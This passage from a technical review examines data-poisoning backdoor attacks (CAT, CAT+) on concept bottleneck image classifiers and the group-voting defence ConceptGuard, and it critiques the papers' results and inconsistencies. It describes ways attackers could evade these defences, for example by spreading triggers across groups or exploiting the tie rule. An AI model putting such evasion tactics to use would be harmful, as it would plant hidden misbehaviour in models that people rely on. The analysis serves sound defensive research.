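PGBD also reduced the success rate of an attack that hides poisoned images among clean ones in activation space, from 98.08% to 0.34% with a BadNets trigger and from 93.15% to 0.40% with WaNet. However, that attack is designed to evade defences that look for separate clusters. An attacker who knew about PGBD could instead try to make the trigger move activations in some other direction.

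Two variants change what the defender needs to know. One treats every class as the target in turn and performed about as well as the main version on most attacks. It also worked when the attacker sent each class to a different target, reducing the attack success rate from 85.06% to 1.04%. The other estimates the direction from a reconstructed trigger. It did worse on semantic triggers, and the mask attack still succeeded 56.67% of the time.

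### What would have to change for a CBM

PGBD would most naturally be applied to a CBM's concept layer, with each species' average concept vector as a prototype. But a CAT trigger uses concepts that have little to do with the target class, so it may not move an image's concept vector towards the target. Suppose the average crow and albatross differ by one point on each of 20 concepts, and the trigger switches on 20 others. The cosine between the trigger's shift and the direction from crow to albatross is then zero. A CAT+ trigger that shares ten concepts with the albatross would have a cosine of 0.5, so PGBD should be better suited to CAT+.

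A penalty at the concept layer would also train the wrong part of the model, because its gradient reaches g but not f, where the hidden rule is. It would be better to apply the penalty at the hidden layer of f, since a triggered crow should look more like an albatross there. The defender could freeze g during the repair so that the concept scores keep their meaning. A linear f has no hidden layer, so the penalty would have to act on its class scores.

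The defender would also need another way to find the target class, because Neural Cleanse missed it in the CAT test. Counting class labels would work on CUB if the training set were available. Otherwise, the defender could treat each of the 200 species as the target in turn. That would take at least 200 passes through the data. With g frozen, the defender could compute the concept vectors once and reuse them, so each pass would be quick.

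The clean set would also have to be larger. Five percent of CUB's training set is about 300 photographs, or 1.5 per species, which is too few to find three cluster centres for each species. The same share of AwA gives about 19 photographs per animal class.

If a search has already recovered the trigger, a simpler repair might be enough. The defender could add the trigger to clean concept vectors, keep the correct species labels, and fine-tune f on these examples so that the trigger no longer affects its predictions. No published work seems to have tested either this repair or PGBD on a CBM.

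## Splitting concepts into groups and taking a vote

Repairing a backdoored CBM requires some idea of which concepts the attacker used. ConceptGuard, a defence that Lai and colleagues released as a preprint in November 2024, works without this knowledge. It splits the concepts into groups, trains a separate classifier on each group, and chooses the class by a vote among the classifiers. If the whole trigger falls in one group, it can corrupt only one vote.

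### The procedure

1. The defender writes each concept as a phrase or sentence. On CUB this only means tidying the attribute name, so "has_bill_shape::dagger" becomes "Bill shape is dagger". AwA's concepts are single words, and Lai and colleagues had GPT-4 expand them, for example from "forest" to "The animal inhabits forests".
2. A text-embedding method turns each phrase into a list of numbers, so that similar phrases get similar lists.
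3. A clustering algorithm called k-means sorts the concepts into m groups. It starts with m centres, assigns each concept to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its concepts, and repeats until the groups settle.
4. The defender makes m copies of the training set. Each copy keeps all the photographs and class labels but only one group's concept labels.
5. The defender trains a complete CBM, called a base classifier, on each copy. In the experiments, each one has its own ResNet-50 encoder and its own label predictor with one hidden layer.
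6. Each base classifier predicts a class for a new photograph, and the class with the most votes wins. A tie goes to the class with the smaller index.

If 𝒢ʲ(c) is the part of the concept vector that belongs to group j, and fʲ is that group's label predictor, the number of votes for class l is

$$N_l = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}\big[f^j(\mathcal{G}^j(c)) = l\big]$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Lai and colleagues call this a majority vote, but the winner only needs more votes than any other class. With four base classifiers and 200 species, two votes can be enough. Even one vote wins if all four disagree and that class has the smallest index.

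The preprint lists three possible embedding methods (TF-IDF, Word2Vec and BERT) but does not specify which one produced the results or list the groups, which makes the grouping hard to reproduce. "Wing colour is black" shares most of its words with both "Wing colour is white" and "Eye colour is black", so the clusters could form around body parts or around colours. The groups can also differ in size, since k-means does not balance them. Four groups on CUB would have 29 concepts each on average, but one might have far fewer.

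Clustering concepts by name has a security advantage. An attacker who edits concept values cannot move a concept to another group, because the groups depend only on the concepts' wording.

Separate encoders help keep the groups apart. If all the groups shared one encoder, false labels for "crown colour is yellow" could affect its scores for other concepts, and leakage could carry traces of the trigger into groups that contain no trigger concept. With separate encoders, each false concept label reaches only one base classifier, though the false class labels still reach all of them.

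### A vote with 12 concepts

Suppose a CBM has 12 concepts, which clustering sorts into four groups by body part. The target class is the black-footed albatross (class 0), and the photograph shows a crow, which has a higher class index. Assume that a base classifier votes "albatross" if its group contains an active trigger concept and "crow" otherwise.

| Group | Concepts | Trigger: striped tail, forked tail | Trigger: striped tail, red eye |
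|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | hooked, dagger-shaped, longer than head | crow | crow |
| Eye | red, black, yellow | crow | **albatross** |
| Wing | black, white, spotted | crow | crow |
| Tail | striped, forked, black | **albatross** | **albatross** |
| Result | | crow wins 3–1 | 2–2 tie, **albatross** wins |

Both triggers have two concepts, but only the one spread over two groups succeeds. Its success also depends on the tie rule. If the crow were class 0 and the albatross class 1, the same four votes would result in "crow".

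A target class with index 0 wins every tie for first place. Any other target wins a tie with the true class only when the true class has a larger index. On CUB, class 0 would therefore win such ties for photographs of all 199 other species, while class 104 would win them for only 95 species. If the main ConceptGuard tests targeted class 0, as the CAT experiments did by default, the tie rule worked against the defence in those tests.

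Ordinary mistakes can also create a tie. If the trigger affects only the tail group, but the bill classifier votes "raven" and the wing classifier votes "blackbird", four classes have one vote each and the albatross wins. If the three unaffected classifiers had the 78.8% average accuracy of the clean CUB base classifiers and made independent errors, at least two would be wrong on about 12% of photographs. In those cases, the one corrupted vote could be enough for the albatross to win.

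An odd number of groups rules out a 2–2 tie but not a 2–2–1 split. The defender could instead decline to classify tied photographs, which would turn the second case in the table into a warning but would also leave some clean photographs unclassified.

### Earlier voting defences

Training classifiers on separate pieces of data and letting them vote predates ConceptGuard. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training examples into k parts using a hash function, a fixed rule for turning an example into a number. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. They train one base classifier on each part, so an inserted example can corrupt only one vote. They proved that at least half of their test predictions would withstand more than 500 inserted images on handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10.

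Splitting the training examples into parts would be a poor defence against CAT. A 1% injection rate on CUB means about 60 poisoned records, which could fall in 60 different parts. To keep the corrupted parts in the minority, the defender would need more than 120 parts, each with fewer than 50 photographs to cover 200 species. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example to train several base classifiers. Splitting examples also leaves test inputs unprotected. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that these defences cover backdoors only if the trigger would fail on a model trained without poisoned data.

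In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of $\ell_0$ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) split the features instead. Their method, Feature Partition Aggregation, gives every base classifier all the training examples but only some of the pixels or table columns. An attacker who changes one feature in every training example and in the test input can therefore corrupt only one vote. Their example is a sensor network in which the attacker has taken over one sensor. A dishonest annotator who fills in a single concept for a whole dataset would be in a similar position.

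They also tried a run-off, in which the two classes with the most votes go to a second round and each base classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. If five base classifiers give the crow two votes, the albatross two and the raven one, the albatross wins the tie under ConceptGuard's rule. In a run-off, the classifier that voted "raven" would probably score the crow higher than the albatross, and the crow would then win 3–2. On CIFAR-10, the run-off increased the median number of altered pixels that the ensemble provably tolerates from 11 to 13. ConceptGuard could adopt it without extra training. It would not help with a 2–2 tie among four base classifiers, since each of them already votes for one of the two finalists.

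The closest predecessor is *TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a defence for text classifiers. It uses a hash function to assign each word to one of m groups, so a trigger word such as "cf" always falls in the same group. A separate language model is trained on each group. ConceptGuard uses the same voting formula and tie rule, with concepts in place of words. The ConceptGuard preprint calls the concept vector under test a "testing text" at one point, but its reference list includes none of these earlier defences.

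ConceptGuard replaces the hash function with clustering by meaning. It splits only the concept labels and gives every base classifier the whole photograph, whereas the provable defence by Pei and colleagues splits the words and gives each base classifier only its own share of the text.

On a hate-speech dataset with 10% of the training data poisoned, Pei and colleagues' seven-group ensemble correctly classified 76.09% of untriggered texts from outside the target class, compared with 96.94% for an undefended model. ConceptGuard's ensemble, by contrast, was slightly more accurate on clean photographs than a single CBM, probably because each of its encoders can still use the entire picture, leakage can make up for missing concepts, and combining several separately trained networks usually improves accuracy.

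But the vote may not protect against a trigger in the image itself, because ConceptGuard separates edits to different concept labels but not to different parts of the picture. A yellow square in the corner of a photograph reaches every base classifier, both in training and at test time. If the attacker also changes the class labels, all the classifiers could learn the same pixel trigger through leakage.

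### Grouping by meaning or at random

Grouping concepts by meaning makes sense if the trigger concepts are related. A trigger made of several odd eye colours, for example, would probably fall in one group and so could corrupt only one vote. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes relevant concepts are close in meaning, which may not hold in specialised fields.

It is also doubtful for their own attack, because CAT and CAT+ choose concepts by their statistics and ignore their names. If a 20-concept trigger fell at random among four groups of 29 concepts, it would miss one of the groups less than 1% of the time. All four base classifiers would then usually train on part of the trigger, so ConceptGuard could not be relying on clean groups to outvote a poisoned one.

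Splitting may still weaken the trigger. Each group would get about five of the 20 trigger concepts, and CAT+ was much weaker with five concepts than with 20. The comparison is rough because CAT+ chose its five concepts to work together, while the five in a group would be whichever ones the split put there.

These two effects favour different groupings. The defender would want all of a small trigger's concepts in one group, but an even spread may be better for a large trigger, because the trigger concepts in each group might be too weak to control that group's base classifier. The worst outcome for a four-group defence would be ten trigger concepts in each of two groups, which might be enough to control both groups' votes and force a tie.

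Hammoudeh and Lowd's advice gives some support to both approaches. They recommend spreading out features that repeat the same information, so that every base classifier has enough to do well. On images, they assign neighbouring pixels to different base classifiers, which raised certified accuracy (the share of predictions that are correct and provably protected) by up to 15.6 percentage points over random assignment. Clustering by meaning does roughly the opposite by putting similar concepts together. But they also warn that separating features that are useful in combination loses information. Keeping wing colours and wing patterns together could avoid some of that loss.

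They found no consistent advantage over random assignment for unordered table columns, which resemble concepts more than pixels do. Pei and colleagues also found that three different hash functions gave similar results. Random groups therefore seem a reasonable default for concepts. Lai and colleagues did not compare ConceptGuard with random grouping, so it is unclear whether clustering helps the defence. Clustering may at least produce groups that a person can describe, such as "wing concepts" or "eye concepts".

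### How many groups, and at what cost

With more groups, the attacker has to corrupt more votes and each group contains fewer trigger concepts. Each label predictor also has fewer concepts to use. With ten groups, the average group would have about 12 concepts on CUB and eight or nine on AwA. Lai and colleagues tried three to ten groups and used four for CUB and six for AwA in their main tests. The attack success rate generally fell as they added groups, though unevenly.

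The computation grows roughly in proportion to m, the number of groups. With ten groups, the defender trains ten ResNet-50 encoders and runs every new photograph through all ten. The base classifiers don't depend on each other, so a defender with enough hardware can train them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

Smaller networks would reduce the computation needed. Hammoudeh and Lowd used a compact network for CIFAR-10 that can train from scratch in as little as 60 seconds, which let them run ensembles of more than 100 base classifiers on a desktop computer with one graphics card. CUB's photographs are larger and its classes harder to tell apart, so a network that small might not be accurate enough. Another option would be to share one pretrained encoder with fixed weights and train only a small concept layer and label predictor for each group. The encoder would never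 train on the suspect labels, so the groups would stay separate. Lai and colleagues did not test this design.

### What the vote leaves unexplained

ConceptGuard does not identify the poisoned group. In the 3–1 vote, a user can see that the tail classifier disagreed with the others, but not whether the cause was a backdoor, a blurred tail or an ordinary mistake. The vote also leaves the tail classifier backdoored, so the next triggered photograph will corrupt its vote again.

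Splitting the concepts and taking a vote makes the predictions harder to explain. Instead of a single label predictor, ConceptGuard has m, each with its own hidden layer, and none weighs a bill concept against a wing concept. An explanation would have to be something like "the bill, eye and wing classifiers voted for crow", followed by a separate account of each vote. If it also lists all the predicted concepts, the false "tail is striped" and "tail is forked" will appear in the description of a correctly classified crow.

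The tied vote is worse for the user. The albatross's two votes come from the eye and tail groups, so an explanation based on the winning votes would cite the red eye and the striped tail. These are the concepts the attacker planted, and nothing in the vote marks them as suspicious.

Interventions also become less powerful, because correcting a concept can change only the vote of its own group. A user who fixes every wing concept changes at most one vote out of m. If a photograph of a crow gets three votes for "raven" and one for "crow", the user has to correct concepts in at least two groups for "crow" to win outright. Lai and colleagues say that ConceptGuard preserves the interpretability of CBMs, but they measured only classification accuracy and attack success, not concept accuracy or how useful the explanations are.

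TextGuard includes an optional step that could help. Pei and colleagues first train an ordinary classifier on the suspect data. For each training text, they remove one word at a time and list the five words whose removal most changes the classifier's hidden features. They treat a word as suspect if it is listed for at least K texts. They then split only the suspect words among the groups and give all the other words to every base classifier.

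On the hate-speech data, with a single word as the trigger, splitting every word gave a clean accuracy of 86.68% and an attack success rate of 20.45%. Splitting only the suspect words, with K set to 20, raised clean accuracy to 91.15% and lowered attack success to 12.08%. But when the trigger was a sentence structure, splitting only the suspect words raised attack success from 32.69% to 44.20%.

A version for CBMs could reset one concept at a time and measure the change in the hidden layer of f. This would give the user a list of suspicious concepts to check against the photographs, and the other concepts could stay together in every base classifier. The defence would be weaker if the search missed part of the trigger, because the missed concepts would reach every base classifier.

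Lai and colleagues describe their defence again in the April 2026 journal version of CAT, where they call it a prototype and do not use the name ConceptGuard. They also write that CBMs lack "formal or provably effective defense strategies", although they had claimed a provable defence in the 2024 preprint. The journal version adds no random grouping, run-off vote or search for suspect concepts. Its attack success rates for three to six groups on CUB are identical to the preprint's, so the two papers appear to report the same runs.

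## Measured results of group voting

In their main experiments, Lai and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data and compared ConceptGuard with a single CBM trained on the same data. They used four groups and a 20-concept trigger on CUB, and six groups and a 17-concept trigger on AwA. They trained all the networks with the same settings.

| Dataset | Attack | ASR, single CBM | ASR, ConceptGuard | Clean accuracy, single CBM | Clean accuracy, ConceptGuard |
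|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | None | – | – | 81.65% | 83.03% |
| CUB | CAT | 44.66% | 11.55% | 78.01% | 78.75% |
| CUB | CAT+ | 89.68% | 17.16% | 78.66% | 78.56% |
| AwA | None | – | – | 90.46% | 91.30% |
| AwA | CAT | 48.24% | 13.68% | 87.86% | 91.20% |
| AwA | CAT+ | 63.81% | 9.24% | 88.32% | 91.21% |

ConceptGuard prevented most of the misclassifications that each of the four attacks caused, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. But the backdoor still worked fairly often. At a success rate of 17.16%, the model assigns roughly 1,000 of CUB's approximately 5,800 test photographs to the attacker's class. An unpoisoned model would assign about six there by mistake.

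The attack's success rate also doesn't measure how often the vote gets the species right. If a photograph of a crow with the trigger is classified as a raven, the attack has failed, but the classification is still wrong. Lai and colleagues do not report accuracy on triggered photographs.

Group voting also uses four or six networks while the baseline uses one, which may explain the small gain in clean accuracy. A fairer baseline would be four CBMs that each use all 116 concepts and then vote. All four would probably learn the full trigger, so splitting the concepts is still the likely reason for the lower attack success.

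### Results by trigger size and injection rate

Lai and colleagues repeated the CUB test with five trigger sizes and three injection rates. Each cell in the table shows the attack success rate on a single CBM, then the rate with ConceptGuard. The results for 20 concepts match their four-group runs, so the table presumably uses four groups throughout.

| Attack | Trigger size | 2% injected | 5% injected | 10% injected |
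|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 12 | 13.97% → 12.30% | 24.05% → 11.45% | 38.08% → 27.55% |
| CAT | 15 | 11.94% → 10.01% | 22.97% → 10.91% | 38.72% → 30.53% |
| CAT | 17 | 25.07% → 3.94% | 46.69% → 16.66% | 61.28% → 20.32% |
| CAT | 20 | 30.33% → 15.29% | 44.66% → 11.55% | 60.48% → 38.50% |
| CAT | 23 | 20.42% → 23.28% | 32.48% → 25.56% | 47.02% → 48.20% |
| CAT+ | 12 | 38.88% → 21.69% | 57.60% → 34.49% | 68.49% → 44.69% |
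| CAT+ | 15 | 31.97% → 14.68% | 41.64% → 38.46% | 47.29% → 43.84% |
| CAT+ | 17 | 49.22% → 31.94% | 58.31% → 38.88% | 71.20% → 31.21% |
| CAT+ | 20 | 72.36% → 11.78% | 89.68% → 17.16% | 92.40% → 34.21% |
| CAT+ | 23 | 87.40% → 22.38% | 91.71% → 42.37% | 86.90% → 40.49% |

ConceptGuard lowered the success rate in 28 of the 30 settings. The rate rose slightly in the other two, which were CAT with 23 concepts at 2% and 10%.

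The main experiment was a favourable case for ConceptGuard. At a 5% injection rate, CAT+ succeeded against ConceptGuard 17.16% of the time with a 20-concept trigger, but between 34% and 42% of the time with each of the other four trigger sizes. Averaged over all 15 settings, ConceptGuard reduced the success rate of CAT+ from 66% to 31% and that of CAT from 35% to 20%. The reduction for CAT+ was about half, compared with four fifths in the main experiment.

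Protection also weakens as the attacker poisons more data, though not in every individual setting. Averaged over the five trigger sizes, CAT+ succeeded against ConceptGuard 20% of the time at a 2% injection rate, 34% at 5% and 39% at 10%, so an attacker who can poison a tenth of the records still has a usable backdoor.

Clean accuracy falls with the injection rate too, because the vote does nothing about the false class labels that every base classifier trains on.

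| Injection rate | Clean accuracy, single CBM | Clean accuracy, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 79.6–81.3% | 81.8–82.4% |
| 5% | 77.7–79.3% | 78.6–80.5% |
| 10% | 72.6–75.1% | 74.5–76.9% |

At 10%, ConceptGuard was 6 to 8.5 points less accurate than without an attack. It was still slightly more accurate than the single CBM, but a developer would have as much reason to investigate the drop as with the single CBM.

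### More groups do not reliably help

The next table gives attack success rates for different numbers of groups, with 20-concept triggers on CUB and 17-concept triggers on AwA. One group means no defence.

| Groups | CUB 5%, CAT | CUB 5%, CAT+ | CUB 10%, CAT | CUB 10%, CAT+ | AwA 5%, CAT | AwA 5%, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.66% | 89.68% | 60.48% | 92.40% | 48.24% | 63.81% |
| 3 | 30.78% | 42.75% | 41.67% | 57.46% | 28.84% | 57.56% |
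| 4 | 11.55% | 17.16% | 38.50% | 34.21% | 48.77% | 5.36% |
| 5 | 25.95% | 16.64% | 29.55% | 28.24% | 10.54% | 67.54% |
| 6 | 23.84% | 20.12% | 29.55% | 28.78% | 13.68% | 9.24% |
| 7 | 15.41% | 24.50% | 23.70% | 49.01% | 17.71% | 5.66% |
| 8 | 17.70% | 30.92% | 35.27% | 51.72% | 9.90% | 5.87% |
| 9 | 15.23% | 25.35% | 24.13% | 31.35% | 7.49% | 9.96% |
| 10 | 10.22% | 19.33% | 25.87% | 43.93% | 3.73% | 5.15% |

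Lai and colleagues conclude that attack success generally falls as the number of groups rises. This is broadly true for CAT on AwA from four groups onwards. For CAT+ on CUB, however, the attack success rate is lowest with five groups and nearly twice as high with eight, at both injection rates.

On AwA, ConceptGuard's effectiveness varies erratically with the number of groups. With four groups, it almost eliminates CAT+ but does nothing against CAT. With five, it works well against CAT, but CAT+ succeeds 67.54% of the time, more often than with no defence. Adding a sixth group lowers CAT+'s success rate to 9.24%.

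Part of the reason may be that changing the number of groups also changes which concepts are grouped together. The clustering algorithm starts again for each number, so going from five groups to six can rearrange all the concepts instead of just dividing one group. If a trigger happened to have a strong set of concepts in three of five groups, the new arrangement might scatter them. Testing several groupings with the same number of groups would separate the effect of the number from the effect of the arrangement, but Lai and colleagues report only one result for each number.

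A defender would have trouble choosing the number of groups well, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger, which the defender doesn't have. The main CUB test used four groups, which gave the best protection at a 5% injection rate if the defender must prepare for both attacks, but five or six groups did better at 10%. Lai and colleagues do not explain how they chose four. They did not choose the number with the best results on AwA, where they used six groups although ten did better against both attacks. A defender could plant a made-up trigger in a trusted dataset and tune the groups against it, but a grouping that works well against one trigger may not work against another.

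Clean accuracy changes more predictably. Lai and colleagues report these figures for a 5% injection rate in the attack paper's version of the CUB experiment.

| Groups | No attack | CAT | CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.09% | 77.79% | 77.17% |
| 4 | 83.03% | 78.75% | 78.56% |
| 5 | 84.24% | 79.51% | 80.76% |
| 6 | 84.12% | 80.43% | 80.43% |

With ten groups, accuracy under CAT+ was higher than that of the single CBM without an attack. Adding networks seems to average out more of the ordinary mistakes, whether or not it also weakens the trigger.

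### Why voting weakens a trigger

The ConceptGuard preprint gives two explanations of why group voting works. In a diagram, the trigger "olive eyes" falls in one of three groups, so the two clean base classifiers outvote the poisoned one. In the discussion of the results, Lai and colleagues instead attribute the effect to splitting the concepts into groups, which disrupts the trigger's pattern and makes it harder for a model to memorise.

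The diagram probably doesn't describe the main tests, since a 20-concept trigger spread at random would almost always reach all four CUB groups. On AwA, with 17 trigger concepts and six groups, the chance that at least one group is clean (contains no trigger concepts) is about 19%, but one clean group cannot outvote the other five. Clean groups could be more common than this because concepts are grouped by meaning, not at random, but the vote would still need most of the groups to be clean.

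Dilution is a likelier explanation, since each CUB base classifier sees only about five trigger concepts. With a trigger that small and a 5% injection rate, CAT+ fooled a single CBM only 28% of the time. The vote then reduces the success rate further, because the target class usually needs more than one vote. If each of m base classifiers responds to its part of the trigger with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least k respond is

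$$P(\text{at least } k) = \sum_{i=k}^{m} \binom{m}{i} p^i (1-p)^{m-i}$$

With four base classifiers and p = 0.28, at least two respond for about 32% of photographs and at least three for 7%. The target class always wins with three votes, and it wins with two if the tie is broken in its favor. The measured 17.16% falls between these estimates.

The same formula shows that voting can also help an attack, because it suppresses a response only when most base classifiers lack it and strengthens one that most of them share. With five base classifiers, three votes guarantee a win. If each responds 30% of the time, the target gets at least three votes for 16% of photographs, but if each responds 60% of the time, it gets them for 68%. This may be how CAT+ reached 67.54% with five groups on AwA, but nobody has published the separate response rates needed to confirm it.

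Dilution doesn't fully explain the results. A five-concept CAT trigger fooled a single CBM only 2% of the time. If the four base classifiers were equally resistant, at least one would respond for about 8% of photographs, and two or more for 0.2%, but ConceptGuard assigned 11.55% of them to the target class. The estimate is also too low for ten groups on CUB. Each group would have about two trigger concepts, so the target class should rarely win, but CAT+ still succeeded 19.33% of the time.

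One reason may be that splitting leaves each base classifier with fewer clean concepts as well as fewer triggered ones. Twenty of 116 concepts is about 17%, and so is five of 29 or two of 12. If two concepts are false for an image of a crow, a single CBM still has 114 others that describe a crow, while a base classifier with both among its 12 concepts has only ten.

Two concepts can also be a strong signal in the poisoned data. If each is normally on for 10% of birds, independently of the other, and the injection rate is 5%, then a base classifier that learned to predict "albatross" whenever both are on would match the training labels for about 84% of the images with both on.

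The groups may also be uneven, with eight or ten trigger concepts in one and hardly any in another. The base classifiers may be fooled by the same photographs, such as those of birds that already look like the target species, so their votes would coincide more often than the formula assumes. Lai and colleagues don't report the number of trigger concepts in each group or each base classifier's own success rate, which would help to separate these explanations.

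At a 5% injection rate, the success rate of CAT+ against ConceptGuard dropped from 38.88% with 17 trigger concepts to 17.16% with 20. The larger trigger should contain the smaller one, so if both tests used the same groups, every base classifier faced at least as many trigger concepts as before, and dilution predicts a higher success rate or no change. The three extra concepts may have interfered with the others, or the result may vary a lot between training runs. Such variation would be a problem for the main CUB result, which comes from this 20-concept setting.

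### Results for other target classes

Lai and colleagues also tested ConceptGuard with 13 other CUB target classes, every eighth class from 8 to 104. They used a 20-concept trigger and report an injection rate of 5%. Against ConceptGuard, CAT's success rate ranged from 4.49% to 25.31% and averaged 13.6%. CAT+'s ranged from 9.52% to 30.52% and averaged 16.3%. These averages are close to the main CUB results, so the attacks' remaining success there is probably not specific to one target class.

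The results without a defence are less trustworthy. All 26 clean accuracies (13 classes under two attacks) are identical to those Lai and colleagues report in the attack paper for the same classes at a 10% injection rate, rather than 5%. Of the 26 attack success rates, 17 also match, and the other nine appear in the attack paper under a different class.

| Target class | Attack | Undefended ASR in the ConceptGuard preprint | Class with that ASR in the attack paper | Attack paper's ASR for the target class | ASR with ConceptGuard |
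|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | CAT | 35.48% | 28 | 0.52% | 17.24% |
| 104 | CAT | 53.02% | 108 | 1.07% | 12.80% |
| 32 | CAT+ | 17.87% | 28 | 2.32% | 9.52% |
| 40 | CAT+ | 23.77% | 44 | 10.40% | 12.49% |
| 48 | CAT+ | 95.11% | 52 | 4.51% | 22.14% |
| 80 | CAT+ | 75.83% | 84 | 3.71% | 11.85% |
| 88 | CAT+ | 72.71% | 92 | 32.44% | 25.02% |
| 96 | CAT+ | 62.16% | 100 | 11.64% | 14.78% |
| 104 | CAT+ | 40.42% | 112 | 0.07% | 16.03% |

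In all nine cases, the preprint's figure is higher than the attack paper's for that class, which makes the defence look better than it should. The average undefended success rate of CAT+ over the 13 classes is 58.8% in the preprint, but 34.0% with the attack paper's figures. In eight of the nine cases, the attack succeeded more often against ConceptGuard than the attack paper reports for an undefended model.

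The results with ConceptGuard look like runs at a 5% injection rate. Their clean accuracy is between 79.5% and 81.1%, close to the other four-group runs at 5% and well above those at 10%. So the table appears to compare a defended model at 5% with an undefended one at 10%. This mismatch would also explain most of the apparent gain in clean accuracy, which is about five points in this table but at most 2.2 points in the trigger-size tests at 5%.

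Class 104 had the oddest result. CAT+ almost never worked on it without a defence, even with 10% of the data poisoned, but succeeded 16.03% of the time against ConceptGuard. If both figures are right, splitting the concepts may make some species vulnerable to attacks that a single CBM resists well. Checking this would require results for the same classes with no defence and 5% of the data poisoned, which Lai and colleagues have not published.

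### How much the results could vary

Lai and colleagues give one number for each setting, with no repeated runs or error bars. The two papers each report success rates for 30 of the same undefended CUB settings, with trigger sizes from 12 to 23 and injection rates of 2%, 5% and 10%. These rates differ by 4.5 points on average and by at most 13.5 points, for CAT+ with 17 concepts and a 2% injection rate. The differences are only a rough guide to ordinary variation, because the experiments ran on different hardware and the unattacked models differed by about one point in accuracy.

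By that standard, the large reductions in the main experiments are very unlikely to be chance. CAT's rise from 20.42% to 23.28% with 23 concepts could easily be noise, and so could CAT+'s fall from 41.64% to 38.46% with 15. The 67.54% result on AwA is only 3.7 points above the undefended rate, so it is better evidence that ConceptGuard failed there than that it did harm. ConceptGuard's results could vary more than a single CBM's, because the clustering algorithm may produce different groups each time.

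The preprint also has smaller inconsistencies. It lists ConceptGuard's clean accuracy on AwA under attack as 91.20% and 91.21% in one table, but 90.20% and 90.21% in another. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 0.1 points if the first table is right, or 1.1 points if the second is. The clean accuracy of the undefended CUB model under CAT+ also appears as both 78.66% and 78.86%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall conclusion.

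Testing ConceptGuard in more settings would matter more than tidying its tables of results. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, ran more than 3,000 experiments, and found that a defence's effectiveness varies substantially with the dataset, the network and the attack. ConceptGuard has results for two datasets, one type of encoder and two closely related attacks, both from the group that designed the defence. It has no results with a Vision Transformer, although the same researchers showed that CAT+ works on one. CUB is at least a harder test than handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, which Abad and colleagues found were used to evaluate over 73% of defences.

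None of the ConceptGuard results appear to come from altered photographs. A single altered photograph would have to fool several encoders at once, so ConceptGuard might do better in practice than in its reported results.

It is hard to estimate how much better, because the two versions of the attack paper differ on which attack was used in the one image-level test on an undefended CBM. The journal version reports the test's 53.29% success rate for CAT+. An earlier preprint by Lai and colleagues reports the same figure for CAT, which reached only 59.28% with a directly written trigger. The preprint also reports that 72.17% of the altered photographs produced the trigger. Using photographs instead of writing the trigger directly would therefore lower the success rate by about 40 points according to the journal version and about six according to the preprint.

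## What the voting guarantee covers, and attackers who know the groups

In the ConceptGuard preprint, Lai and colleagues prove that the vote's prediction does not change if the trigger is small enough. A photograph's certified size is the largest trigger for which the proof works on that photograph. The certified size is at most one concept on CUB and two on AwA with the numbers of groups used in the main tests, for any predicted class except class 0. The attacks in those tests used 12 to 23 concepts on CUB and 17 on AwA, so the guarantee does not explain the measured results. The proof also has a gap when the attacker changes class labels, as CAT and CAT+ do.

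### From votes to a certified size

Suppose that, without a trigger, class y wins with N_y votes and another class l gets N_l. Each concept belongs to one group, so a trigger with |e| concepts can reach at most |e| groups. In the worst case, all of those groups had voted for y and now vote for l. Class y loses |e| votes and l gains |e|, which shrinks the gap between them by 2|e|. Class y still wins if

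$$N_y - |e| \;\geq\; N_l + |e| + \mathbb{1}[y > l]$$

The last term is 1 if l has the smaller index, and would therefore win a tie, and 0 otherwise. This has to hold for every rival class, so the certified size is

$$\sigma = \frac{N_y - \max_{l \neq y}\big(N_l + \mathbb{1}[y > l]\big)}{2}$$

A trigger cannot contain half a concept, so in practice σ rounds down. In the examples below, the albatross is class 0 and the other birds have higher indices.

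| Groups | Votes without a trigger | σ | Largest certified trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | crow 4 | 1.5 | 1 concept |
| 4 | crow 3, albatross 1 | 0.5 | none |
| 6 | crow 6 | 2.5 | 2 concepts |
| 6 | crow 5, albatross 1 | 1.5 | 1 concept |

When all m base classifiers agree on a class other than class 0, σ is (m − 1)/2. This best case gives the number of groups a defender would need against the triggers that Lai and colleagues tested.

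| Trigger size | Unanimous groups needed | Average concepts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (CUB) | 25 | 4.6 |
| 17 (AwA) | 35 | 2.4 |
| 20 (CUB) | 41 | 2.8 |
| 23 (CUB) | 47 | 2.5 |

A defender could train 41 networks, but each label predictor would have to distinguish 200 species using about three concepts. The classifiers would probably disagree often, or agree only because their concept scores leaked other information about the class.

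The guarantee does cover some large triggers, because the proof depends on how many groups a trigger reaches and uses the number of concepts only as an upper limit on that number. If all 20 trigger concepts were wing colours and patterns in a single group, they could change only one vote, so a unanimous vote among four groups would withstand them. CAT and CAT+ ignore the concepts' names, so they are very unlikely to produce such a trigger.

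Triggers small enough for the guarantee to cover are weak even without a defence. With six groups, the guarantee covers two-concept triggers on AwA. Lai and colleagues measured success rates of 0.5% to 15.2% for two-concept triggers on undefended models trained on that dataset, across two target classes and injection rates of 2% to 10%. With four groups, the guarantee covers one-concept triggers, which Lai and colleagues did not test.

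### No certified accuracy

The usual way to report such a guarantee is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified size is at least t. Lai and colleagues define this quantity but report no values for it, giving only ordinary accuracy and attack success rates. They write that "in terms of certified guarantees" the method reduced attack success by over 70%, but they measured that reduction against two particular attacks, whereas a certificate would cover every trigger up to a stated size.

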